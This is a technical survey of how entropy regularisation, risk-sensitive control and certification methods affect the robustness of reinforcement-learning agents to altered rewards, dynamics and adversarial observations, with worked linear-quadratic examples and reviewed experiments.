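Ashlag and colleagues study a bonus for state entropy as an alternative to policy entropy. Let d(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, and |S| the number of states. For altered rewards, they prove an exact result, written here for the average reward per step:

$$\min_{\tilde r}\mathbb E_{\pi}[\tilde r]=\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(d)-\log|S|\big)-\epsilon$$

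The limit on the adversary has the same form as the earlier condition on policy entropy, with states in place of actions and the average cut in each state in place of the cut to each action. The worst-case average cut in state s is α log(|S|d(s)) + ε, so the adversary makes the largest cuts in the states where the agent spends the most time.

Under policy entropy, the worst-case cut to an action's reward depends only on how often the agent chooses that action in that state, not on how often it visits the state. Under state entropy, the worst case depends on how the agent spreads its visits across the whole environment.

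Suppose an agent starts at a fork and walks down one of two corridors, each ten states long. Choosing a corridor at random instead of always going left adds log 2 nats of policy entropy over the 11-step episode, or 0.063 per step. A random choice between two equivalent movements at any one state in the left corridor would add the same amount without giving the agent a second route. State entropy rises by 0.63 nats when the agent uses both corridors, because it then spreads its visits over twice as many corridor states. The state-entropy bonus therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to learn several routes.

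### The state-entropy bound for dynamics

For altered dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound that requires positive rewards:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}[r]\;\ge\;\exp\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi,p}[\log r]+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(d)-\log|S|\big)-\epsilon\Big)$$

Writing d̃ for the agent's visits under the altered dynamics, the robust set contains all dynamics that satisfy

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1{|S|}\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon$$

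Like the 2022 proof, this proof uses importance weights and Jensen's inequality. It then applies the state-entropy theorem for rewards. Because the condition averages over states, leaving the dynamics unchanged uses none of the budget.

The condition compares visits rather than transition probabilities, so a designer has to work out how a physical change would redirect the agent. As in the 2022 theorem, no finite budget covers a wall that completely blocks part of the agent's usual route, although resistance to blocked routes is a main motivation for using state entropy.

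Suppose every step in the corridor example gives a reward of 10, so the agent averages 10 per step whatever the adversary does. At a temperature of 1 and a budget of zero, the bound guarantees 9.84 if the agent uses both corridors and 5.24 if it always goes left. As the impossibility theorem requires, the bound does not equal the true worst case, which is 10 for both policies.

Adding policy entropy at the same temperature makes the bound looser. The sum of state entropy and average policy entropy is the entropy of state-action pairs. Since the policy is the same under both dynamics, the ratio of old to new visits is the same for every action in a state. The robust set therefore stays the same, but the exponent gains another term:

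$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_d\big[\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))\big]-\log|A|\Big)$$

This term is negative unless the policy is uniform in every state the agent visits. If each state in the example has two actions and the agent randomises only at the fork, the guarantee for using both corridors falls from 9.84 to 5.24, although the policy and its true worst case have not changed.

Ashlag and colleagues warn that their bound may not be tight and that they cannot rule out a benefit from policy entropy, which often helped in their experiments.

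State entropy is also harder to estimate. With a standard nearest-neighbour method, the error shrinks as n^(−1/D) for n trajectories and D state dimensions, whereas the error for policy entropy shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the error in six dimensions therefore takes 64 times as many trajectories for state entropy and four times as many for policy entropy. Training on estimates from too few trajectories can also make the agent less random. If training measures state entropy on one trajectory at a time, the agent can score well by always taking the same long route through many states, which leaves it with no alternative if an obstacle blocks that route.

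## A linear control problem worked through

The theorems so far bound an agent's return but do not show how entropy changes the controller. In linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem, a few lines of algebra give the optimal policy at every temperature, which makes it easy to calculate how large a change in the dynamics that policy can tolerate.

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as the tilt of a balancing robot, and the next state is

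$$x'=1.2x+u+w$$

where u is the agent's action and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Left alone, the tilt grows by 20% per step. Each step costs x² + u², and the agent minimises the average cost, so its reward is −(x² + u²).

Without an entropy bonus, the expected future cost from state x is Px² plus a constant, for some number P. The agent therefore picks the u that minimises x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)². The answer is u = −Kx, where the gain K = 1.2P/(1 + P) sets how strongly the controller pushes back. Substituting this action must give Px² again, which leads to the Riccati equation for this problem:

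$$P=1+\frac{1.44P}{1+P}$$

Its positive solution is P ≈ 1.952, so K ≈ 0.794. The average cost is also 1.952, because the noise has variance 1.

If the true coefficient is a instead of 1.2, the controller multiplies the state by a − 0.794 at each step. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the controller tolerates any coefficient between −0.206 and 1.794. Above 1.794, the tilt and the cost grow without limit.

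### The same gain at every temperature

Completing the square shows that action u in state x leads to a total cost of (1 + P)(u + Kx)², plus terms that do not depend on u. The MaxEnt policy is the softmax of minus this cost, which is a normal distribution:

$$\pi(u|x)=\mathcal N\Big(-Kx,\;\frac{\alpha}{2(1+P)}\Big)$$

The temperature affects only the variance, which is about 0.169α. The variance is the same in every state, so the entropy bonus is too, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. P and K therefore do not depend on the temperature, and the stability limit is 1.794 at every temperature.

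Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, prove this separation for continuous-time systems. They show that solving the problem with entropy immediately gives the solution without it, and vice versa. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove it for discrete time steps and discounted costs. Their result covers many states and actions, and the noise does not have to be normally distributed. They also show that their policy is optimal among all randomised policies, not only normally distributed ones.

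The random actions raise the average cost by α/2, which is (1 + P) times their variance. At a temperature of 1, the cost rises from 1.952 to 2.452. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou found the same increase in continuous time, where it totals α/(2ρ) at discount rate ρ and does not depend on the dynamics or the cost function. If the engineer removes the randomness after training and always applies the average action, the cost returns to 1.952 and the controller is identical to one trained without entropy.

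Changing the noise model does change the gain. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Diaz, Li and Zhang, 2025) studies noise that multiplies the state or the action instead of being added to them. Suppose the coefficient in the example varies randomly from step to step around 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without discounting, the paper's formula gives a gain of 0.879, again at every temperature. With this gain, the system would stay stable up to a fixed coefficient of 1.879.

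### How far the counterexample reaches

This example disproves the general claim that training with entropy makes a controller more robust to altered dynamics. It does not contradict Eysenbach and Levine's 2022 theorem, which requires positive rewards. The cost here has no upper limit, so adding a constant cannot make all the rewards positive.

The example also doesn't rule out that entropy helps in other tasks. Here each state has a single best action, and the MaxEnt agent's choices cluster around it. In a task with several distinct routes, the same bonus can lead the agent to learn more than one.

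Practice at recovering also cannot improve the exact solution, which already gives the right action in every state, including states the agent almost never visits. A neural network is not guaranteed to give the right action in those states.

The gain is independent of the temperature partly because random actions reduce the reward by the same amount in every state. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou point out that the best policy is still a normal distribution in many nonlinear problems, as long as the dynamics are linear in the action and the reward is quadratic in it. But the variance may then differ between states. If it does, the entropy bonus draws the agent towards states where random actions do little harm, and the agent's average action can change with the temperature.

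### Risk-sensitive control

An older method does change the gain. Risk-sensitive control penalises variable costs as well as high ones, by minimising

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\cdot\frac2\theta\log\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\frac\theta2\sum_{t}(x_t^2+u_t^2)\Big)\Big]$$

The exponential gives extra weight to high-cost episodes. For a small risk parameter θ, the objective is approximately the average cost plus θ/4 times the variance of the total cost, divided by the number of steps. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) gives the Riccati equation for this problem. In the example, it replaces P on the right-hand side of the ordinary equation with P/(1 − θP), which assigns a higher cost to a large next state.

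At θ = 0.1, P rises to 2.035 and the adjusted value is 2.555. The gain is then 1.2 × 2.555/3.555 ≈ 0.862, and the controller stays stable up to a coefficient of about 1.862.

The same controller is the best response to an adversary who changes the noise distribution and is penalized 2/θ, or 20 units of cost, for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The adversary's best attack pushes the next state away from zero by an average of 0.086x and raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.26. Its KL divergence is 0.014 nats when x is 0 and 0.386 nats when x is 10, so the attack is stronger farther from zero, where the agent can lose more.

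The table gives the average cost per step when the true coefficient differs from 1.2. A MaxEnt controller that always takes its average action has the same costs as the ordinary controller.

| True coefficient | Ordinary controller | MaxEnt at temperature 1 | Risk-sensitive at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| 1.6 | 4.66 | 5.62 | 3.82 |
| 1.7 | 9.14 | 10.86 | 5.84 |
| 1.8 | No limit | No limit | 14.42 |

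The random actions add more to the cost as the coefficient rises, because each disturbance takes longer to die out. They add 0.50 when the coefficient is 1.2 and 1.72 when it is 1.7. Risk sensitivity raises the cost by less than 1% at 1.2 and lowers it by more than a third at 1.7.

Increasing θ raises the nominal cost. As θ approaches 0.41, the gain approaches 1.2, which cancels the whole tilt at each step. The stability limit then approaches 2.2 and the nominal cost approaches 2.44, about the same as for MaxEnt at a temperature of 1. For larger θ, the objective is infinite under every controller.

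The controller is stable for coefficients from K − 1 to K + 1, so a higher gain K moves this range upwards without widening it. The nominal coefficient of 1.2 is then closer to the middle. At θ = 0.1, the controller loses stability when the coefficient falls below −0.138 instead of −0.206.

Zhang, Hu and Başar also describe a link to H-infinity control. At θ = 0.1, the objective is finite only for stabilising controllers that amplify disturbances by a factor of less than 1/√0.1, or 3.16. The ordinary controller already meets this limit, with a factor of 2.15, and the risk-sensitive controller reduces it to 1.99. The MaxEnt controller's average action gives 2.15 at every temperature. Maximum-entropy H-infinity control is closely related to risk-sensitive control, but its "entropy" describes the system's response to disturbances, not the randomness of the actions.

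### A soft maximum and a soft minimum

Both methods use a log-sum-exp function. MaxEnt RL applies it to the agent's actions. With a KL penalty to a reference policy π0, the value of a state is

$$\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big]$$

This is a soft maximum, because actions with high values dominate the average. Risk-sensitive control applies the function to the next states, with two changes of sign:

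$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]$$

This is a soft minimum, in which bad outcomes dominate. Here λ is the adversary's price per nat, which was 20 in the example.

Suppose two equally likely possibilities are worth 10 and 0, and α and λ are both 5. The plain average is 5. If the possibilities are actions, their soft maximum is 7.17, because the agent can favour the better one. If they are next states, their soft minimum is 2.83, because the agent cannot choose which one occurs.

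The soft minimum has an adversarial form, which the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) derives for robust control:

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{p}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]=\min_{\tilde p}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\tilde p}[V(s')]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The soft maximum has a matching form, in which the agent maximises its own KL-penalised value. The choice between maximising and minimising determines the attitude to risk (*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, 2025).

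A fixed λ penalizes the adversary for each nat of KL divergence but does not limit the total. The earlier formula for KL robust sets instead uses a fixed limit and sets λ to match. *InFlow* (2026), a method for planning seasonal energy storage, applies log-sum-exp in one program both to controls, to smooth the choice between them, and to transitions, to guard against errors in the model.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, also combine risk-sensitive control with a bonus for randomness. They prove that in linear-quadratic problems with normally distributed noise, the bonus does not change the average action. Adding it to the risk-sensitive controller in the example therefore leaves the gain at 0.862.

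They also prove that if the dynamics are deterministic, the MaxEnt policy is optimal at every level of risk sensitivity, and suggest that this helps explain why MaxEnt control is robust. The example suggests a more limited reading, because with deterministic dynamics each action has only one possible next state, so the soft minimum equals that state's value and adds no caution. If the noise w were zero, the gain would be 0.794 at every risk parameter, and the controller would still fail above 1.794.

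### The soft minimum in recent reinforcement learning

Ito and Kashima tested a risk-sensitive version of soft actor-critic on a simulated pendulum. They trained controllers on a pendulum of length 1, then lengthened it to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. The more risk-averse controllers lost less performance. At a length of 1.5, standard soft actor-critic had a second cluster of high-cost episodes, while the costs of the most risk-averse controller barely changed.

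The evidence is limited because it comes from one selected controller per setting, and training failed at slightly stronger settings. The simulator also adds no noise, so the paper's theorem implies that the exact optimum would be the same at every setting. The differences between settings therefore probably come from how the neural networks approximated that optimum.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) deals with the lack of noise by drawing next states from a set of simulators with different physical parameters. A second network predicts how strongly to weight the bad outcomes in each situation, subject to a KL limit. The method also trains more often on the simulators where the current policy does worst. It outperformed other robust methods when the dynamics were altered.

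Kim and Sreenath explain that they do not simply use the worst sampled outcome, because making one of m equally likely outcomes certain takes log m nats, or 2.77 for 16 samples, which may exceed the adversary's limit. The adversary has a separate limit for each state and action, so some deterministic policy is optimal and randomising brings no benefit, as in the earlier example with separate budgets.

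Learning such policies can require a lot of data. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn only by acting in the nominal environment, under either a KL limit or a KL penalty. If the altered dynamics often lead to states that the agent almost never sees in training, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) constructs problems in which the data required grows exponentially with the risk parameter divided by 1 − γ.

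## Perturbed observations: bounds on how far the policy shifts

In every theorem so far, the agent sees its true state. An adversary who attacks observations falsifies what the agent sees, such as the puck's position in the pushing task.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, the adversary picks a false state ŝ, usually within a fixed radius of s. The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), but the environment transitions from the true state s. Random sensor error, which researchers have tested in chaotic systems, is a milder version of the problem. A hostile prompt alters a language model's observations much as this adversary alters the agent's.

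The theorems on altered rewards and dynamics do not cover false observations. They hold the policy fixed and change the environment, whereas a false observation changes the agent's action while the environment stays the same. Describing the wrong action as a change in the dynamics rarely helps. If a false observation makes a deterministic agent go left instead of right in a deterministic task, the redescribed dynamics make the usual next state impossible, and the 2022 theorem's measure of such a change is infinite.

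For a fixed policy, finding the worst false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's actions are the states it shows the agent. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, and one may not exist. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a circle, where the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. Without an adversary, the best policy has a return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

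An adversary who can show the agent any state in place of the true one reduces this return to 0 by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. An agent that stays or moves with equal probability gets 50 with or without the adversary. Always staying gives 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. Against such an adversary, no policy is optimal from all three starting states.

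More entropy is not always better, even in this example. A policy that stays 90% of the time, regardless of its observation, has a return between 61 and 66 from every state. Its entropy is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for the fifty-fifty policy. The adversary cannot lower either policy's return because neither policy depends on its observations.

### The bound on lost return

A false observation can do little harm if it barely changes the agent's action probabilities. Let D(s) be the total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), G(π) the policy's expected return without the entropy bonus, and G_adv(π) its expected return under the worst false observations. Then

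$$G(\pi)-G_{\text{adv}}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_s\big[D(s)\big]$$

The expectation is over the states the agent visits when there is no attack, with earlier visits counting for more. Zhang and colleagues proved the original version, which uses the largest distance in any state and a slightly smaller constant. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the original proof dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000.

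The constant comes from comparing runs of the agent with and without the attack, using the same random numbers wherever possible. If the distance is at most D in every state, the two runs choose different actions with probability at most D at each step. After the first difference, the attacked agent can lose up to 2 max|r| at every step. Discounting limits the effective number of steps at which a difference can arise to about 1/(1 − γ), and the number afterwards on which the agent can lose reward to about the same. Multiplying these quantities gives the bound.

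The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step on a path, but a single wrong action drops it into a pit, where it loses 1 on that step and every later one. At γ = 0.99, false observations that raise the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.001 cause a loss of 18.2, compared with a bound of 20. The same example shows that the correction is necessary. At γ = 0.5 and a probability of 0.01, the loss is 0.079, which exceeds the bound of 0.06 given by the original constant but not the 0.08 given by the corrected one.

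At γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 give returns between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is 20,000 times the average distance, so it is informative only if that distance is below 0.01. A better proof could not relax this requirement much, because a distance of 0.01 in the path example reduces the agent's return by 100.5.

### How much randomness the bound requires

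Entropy enters through the distance D. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every state, and a false observation moves its mean by d. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, include a proof of the exact distance between two such distributions:

$$D=2\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\;\approx\;0.4\,\frac d\sigma$$

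Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distance depends only on the ratio of the shift to σ, so doubling σ roughly halves the distance when it is small. Zhang and colleagues' approximation is twice as large because their derivation leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation distance.

For a distance below 0.01, σ must be about 40 times the shift in the mean. If a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1 and a false observation shifts the mean command by 0.05, σ has to be 2. More than 60% of the agent's commands would then fall outside the motor's range.

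For a softmax policy, the relevant quantity is how far a false observation moves the action values. If each value moves by at most L, the odds of choosing any group of actions change by a factor of at most exp(2L/α). The largest possible distance is then

$$D\le\tanh\Big(\frac{L}{2\alpha}\Big)$$

Keeping this below 0.01 requires a temperature of at least 50L. Suppose a false observation can move action values by 1, in a task where returns range from −100 to 100. At the minimum temperature of 50, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 10 takes the better one only 55% of the time. Raising the temperature in MaxEnt training also changes the action values, so L may change too.

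In the two-action example with rewards of 2 and 1, the effect depends on the size of the attack. In the table, a false observation makes the better action look worse and the other look better by the same amount, either 0.4 or 0.6. The actual rewards do not change.

| Temperature | Return with no attack | Return, values moved by 0.4 | Return, values moved by 0.6 | Distance D, values moved by 0.6 |
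|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 1.550 | 1.450 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 1.525 | 1.505 | 1.495 | 0.030 |
| No limit | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0 |

Against the weaker attack, the nearly deterministic agent has the highest return, because the better action still looks better. The stronger attack makes the worse action look better, and the uniform policy then does best. The loss from the stronger attack falls steadily as the temperature rises, but mainly because the agent's return without an attack is already lower.

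### The price in nominal return

In the linear control problem, the balancing robot's controller pushes back with 0.794 times the tilt, so misreporting the tilt by up to 0.1 shifts the mean action by up to 0.079. Reducing the distance to 0.01 would require a σ of about 3.2, or a temperature of 59, and would raise the average cost per step from 1.95 to 31.5.

The false readings themselves add at most 0.019 to the average cost, and this amount is the same at every temperature. The extra noise makes the attacked and unattacked policies harder to tell apart without reducing the harm from the attack. Costs in this problem are unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the noise does raise the average cost.

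A uniformly random policy has the highest possible entropy and ignores its observations. Its distance is therefore zero for every false observation, and no attack on its observations can lower its return. It is also useless in any task where the right action depends on the state. A policy that always takes the same action is just as stable, though it has zero entropy. Stability therefore depends on how little the action probabilities change between similar observations.

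Zhang and colleagues therefore train for stability directly. For normally distributed policies, they add a penalty proportional to d²/σ², where d is the largest shift in the mean that any permitted false observation can cause. More noise (a larger σ) would lower this penalty, but they apply it to the network that outputs the mean action, which encourages smoother responses to changes in the observation. The agent can then keep σ small, although a smoother network may change its action too gradually in states that require a sharp change.

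### Certificates from convex relaxation

The bound depends on the largest policy shift that a perturbed observation can cause in a particular network. Trying many observations gives only a lower bound on that shift, because the search may miss a worse one, whereas convex relaxation gives an upper bound.

The method encloses each nonlinear unit of the network between two straight lines. One common unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input x lies between −1 and 3, the output never exceeds 0.75(x + 1). Combining such limits layer by layer gives a range that contains the network's output for every permitted observation. The range is usually wider than necessary. At x = 0, for example, the upper line is at 0.75 while the true output is 0, and such gaps can build up over many layers.

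Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to train and certify agents for Atari games. The adversary could change every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, or one grey level in a standard image. The researchers measured the share of actions during play that no permitted attack could change. The ordinary agents in their table had no certified actions.

| Game | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Robustly trained agent, no attack | Robustly trained agent, attacked | Certified actions of robustly trained agent |
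|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Pong, certifying every action also certifies the return of 21 for the tested episodes, because an agent whose actions never change follows the same path. Certifying 98.4% of actions in BankHeist does not certify the return, since a single changed action can alter everything that follows. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, only 47.5% of the robustly trained agent's actions were certified, yet attacks did not lower its return. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this method cannot certify the return for most reinforcement learning tasks.

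A missing certificate does not prove that an agent is weak. Another agent, trained on observations from a gradient-based search instead of convex relaxation, also kept its return of 21 in Pong under attack, although the certification method failed for all of its actions.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return without certifying each action. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the network receives it. Because the randomness is in the inputs, the policy itself can be deterministic, whereas MaxEnt RL randomises the action after the network has processed the observation.

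Their adversary has a single budget B for the whole episode. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the observations. The adversary can watch how the episode unfolds and save its budget for the moments that matter most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. If the smoothed agent reaches some target with probability p when there is no attack, then under any such attack it reaches the target with probability at least

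$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

The table gives this guarantee for two success rates.

| Success rate with no attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.6% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 61.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

This kind of noise makes a true observation and a slightly altered one hard to tell apart. Nothing the network does afterwards can make them easier to distinguish, so the formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

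Certificates for image classifiers use the same idea, but they do not carry over directly to an agent, because the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise in earlier observations, which the adversary can use to choose its next change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptivity does not lower the worst-case guarantee. For a given total budget, the limit on the loss is the same as if the adversary had used it all on one number in the first observation. They also construct a one-step task in which the loss equals this limit, so no tighter limit can hold for all tasks.

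In practice, they estimate the success rate from 10,000 episodes and certify the return with 95% confidence. Even if every episode succeeds, this establishes only that the success rate is at least about 99.97%. The certified rate then falls below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ.

Kumar and colleagues used networks that were small by current standards. The Cartpole agent, which balances a pole on a cart, had two hidden layers of 256 units. The Mountain Car agent, which must build up enough speed to drive a car up a hill, had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The Pong and Freeway agents used a three-layer convolutional network on images of 84 by 84 pixels. In Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent achieved under attack.

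The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The formula must cover tasks in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, but losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next one. The budget needed to disrupt the whole game grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

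Policy smoothing and convex relaxation suit different attacks. Policy smoothing covers large changes to a few observations if the total budget is small enough, but small changes to every frame can use a large budget. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 uses a budget of 0.33, and doing so for 100 frames uses 3.3. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 3.3, on pixels that range from 0 to 1. Convex relaxation can certify a Pong agent against this attack, but not against a large change to a single frame.

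### Certificates for risk-averse agents

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes a lower bound on a smoothed agent's average return directly by optimisation, instead of estimating the probability of reaching each target. Li and colleagues extend this approach to the risk-sensitive objective of the previous section, which gives extra weight to episodes with low returns.

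Li and colleagues replace the set of possible attacks with a larger, simpler set that contains every distribution over episodes within a fixed divergence of the nominal distribution. Finding the worst distribution in this set reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns. They solve it with simulated episodes and add a margin for sampling error. The certificate holds with 99% confidence.

To bound the divergence, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary alters only the first observation. This leaves out an adversary who waits until a later one, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers that case when the budget is measured by the sum of absolute changes or by the square root of the sum of squared changes. Li and colleagues' formulation also allows other budgets, for which the assumption is still a restriction.

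In tests on Cartpole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine that wears out, moderately risk-averse agents generally had higher certified returns than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average return. The advantage was greatest at large perturbation budgets. In the lunar lander, certified returns rose as the training risk parameter went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the agent had become too cautious.

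The machine example, where early repair costs 2 and failure costs 5, suggests why. A risk-averse agent starts repairs at a lower level of wear, so it makes the same decision over a wider range of readings, and a false reading is less likely to change that decision. This stability comes from caution about bad outcomes, and the agent gets no reward for random actions.

The lunar lander results at large budgets are harder to interpret. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets ranged up to 1. When the budget limits the sum of absolute changes, a value of 0.2 already allows a total variation distance of 0.95 between the nominal and attacked observations. The worst distribution in the relaxed set can then move almost all its probability to the agent's worst episodes. At such budgets, the certificate mainly reflects performance in those episodes, which risk-averse training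 improves.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger search for attacks on trained agents, using three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. The adversary could change every number in every observation by up to a fixed radius.

They trained 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot. The first type, Robust Sarsa, learns how valuable each action is for the victim and looks for observations that lead the victim to choose a bad one. The second type comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), and the third is PA-AD. Both use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to lower the victim's return. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each attack.

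The table compares Zhang and colleagues' fixed-weight penalty with the method that did best under attack on each robot. The best methods adjust the weight during training, increasing it when the estimated loss from an attack exceeds a tolerance.

| Robot | Radius | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, worst attack type | Best method, no attack | Best method, worst attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
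| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The best method lost 4% of its return in HalfCheetah but 43% in Hopper. The strongest type of attack also varied. One agent in Walker2d had a return of 2,667 against Robust Sarsa but 1,603 against PA-AD, so testing it against Robust Sarsa alone would have overstated its robustness.

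These returns are not certified. Andam and colleagues use the theoretical bound to guide training, but they estimate its largest reward from recent episodes, leave out some terms and rescale the gradients. With the full bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 20% at γ = 0.99 would require an average distance of 0.001 or less. To meet that limit, a normally distributed policy would need a standard deviation about 400 times the shift in its mean.

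The returns without an attack come from deterministic versions of the policies. For a deterministic policy, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the action changes, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. These agents' robustness must come mainly from how smoothly their networks respond to observations.

Even the "worst attack" figures exclude the lowest quarter of episode returns, because Andam and colleagues average only the middle half for each attack. An agent that fell over in 20% of its attacked episodes could therefore appear unharmed. They also selected the agents for the final comparison partly by performance under attack, and returns varied widely between episodes.

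The experiments do not show whether entropy helps. The hyperparameter search for the existing methods included entropy weights of 0 and 0.001, but Andam and colleagues do not compare the robustness of agents trained with each.

### When randomness only hides a weakness

An agent that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary Walker2d agent that had a return of 4,620 without an attack. Random false observations lowered the return to 4,480, and an attack based on the value estimates from the agent's own training lowered it to 4,589. Robust Sarsa, an attack that learns new value estimates designed for attacking, lowered it to 914.

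Randomness makes such failures more likely. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this from defences that added noise to the image or the network. A standard attack follows the gradient of the network's output to find a small change to the image that causes a mistake. If the noise changes on every pass, each gradient points partly in a random direction and the attack makes little progress. Stronger attacks averaged the gradient over many random draws and broke several of these defences, showing that the noise had only made the classifiers' vulnerability harder to find.

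Kumar and colleagues also averaged gradients over 128 draws of the noise when attacking their smoothed agents, which reduces the random error in a gradient by a factor of about 11. The attack still did much less damage than the certificate allowed, and they could not tell whether the certificate was too loose or the attack too weak. Unlike a smoothed classifier, which averages its output over many draws before answering, a smoothed agent acts on a single draw, so an attacker can make a bad action look best on average and still fail to make the agent choose it.

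Their certificate does not depend on finding the strongest attack, so it holds whichever explanation is right. A MaxEnt policy that withstands a gradient attack has no such guarantee unless its action probabilities change very little. A fair attack on it must also average over its random actions.

Action noise can also make damage harder to detect by measuring returns directly. In the balancing problem, false readings of the tilt raise the average cost by up to 0.019 at every temperature. Without action noise, an experimenter would need roughly 100,000 steps to detect this increase. At a temperature of 59, the same test would take more than ten million steps because the costs vary so much from step to step.

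## Experiments with neural-network controllers

A direct test of the 2022 theorem on altered dynamics would require training an agent on the pessimistic reward, letting an adversary pick the worst dynamics in the robust set, and measuring the return while the agent keeps sampling its actions from its policy. None of the experiments below uses the pessimistic reward. Most of their perturbations also fall outside the robust set, because the simulators add no noise. If a heavier leg or a new wall changes where the robot ends up, the usual next state becomes impossible.

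The experiments can still show whether entropy-trained controllers cope better with changes, and give some evidence about why. An entropy-trained agent may cope better because it learns several routes, explores more during training or ends up with a smoother network. It may also use a better learning algorithm than the agents it is compared with.

### Changed masses and the choice of algorithm

Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with one set of body masses and tested them with others. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a MaxEnt algorithm by Haarnoja and colleagues, with two methods by Tessler and colleagues, which train an agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. They averaged results over 30 test episodes per agent and trained agents with five random seeds. At a large temperature, SAC did at least as well as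 the methods designed for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that only relatively large temperatures make an agent robust.

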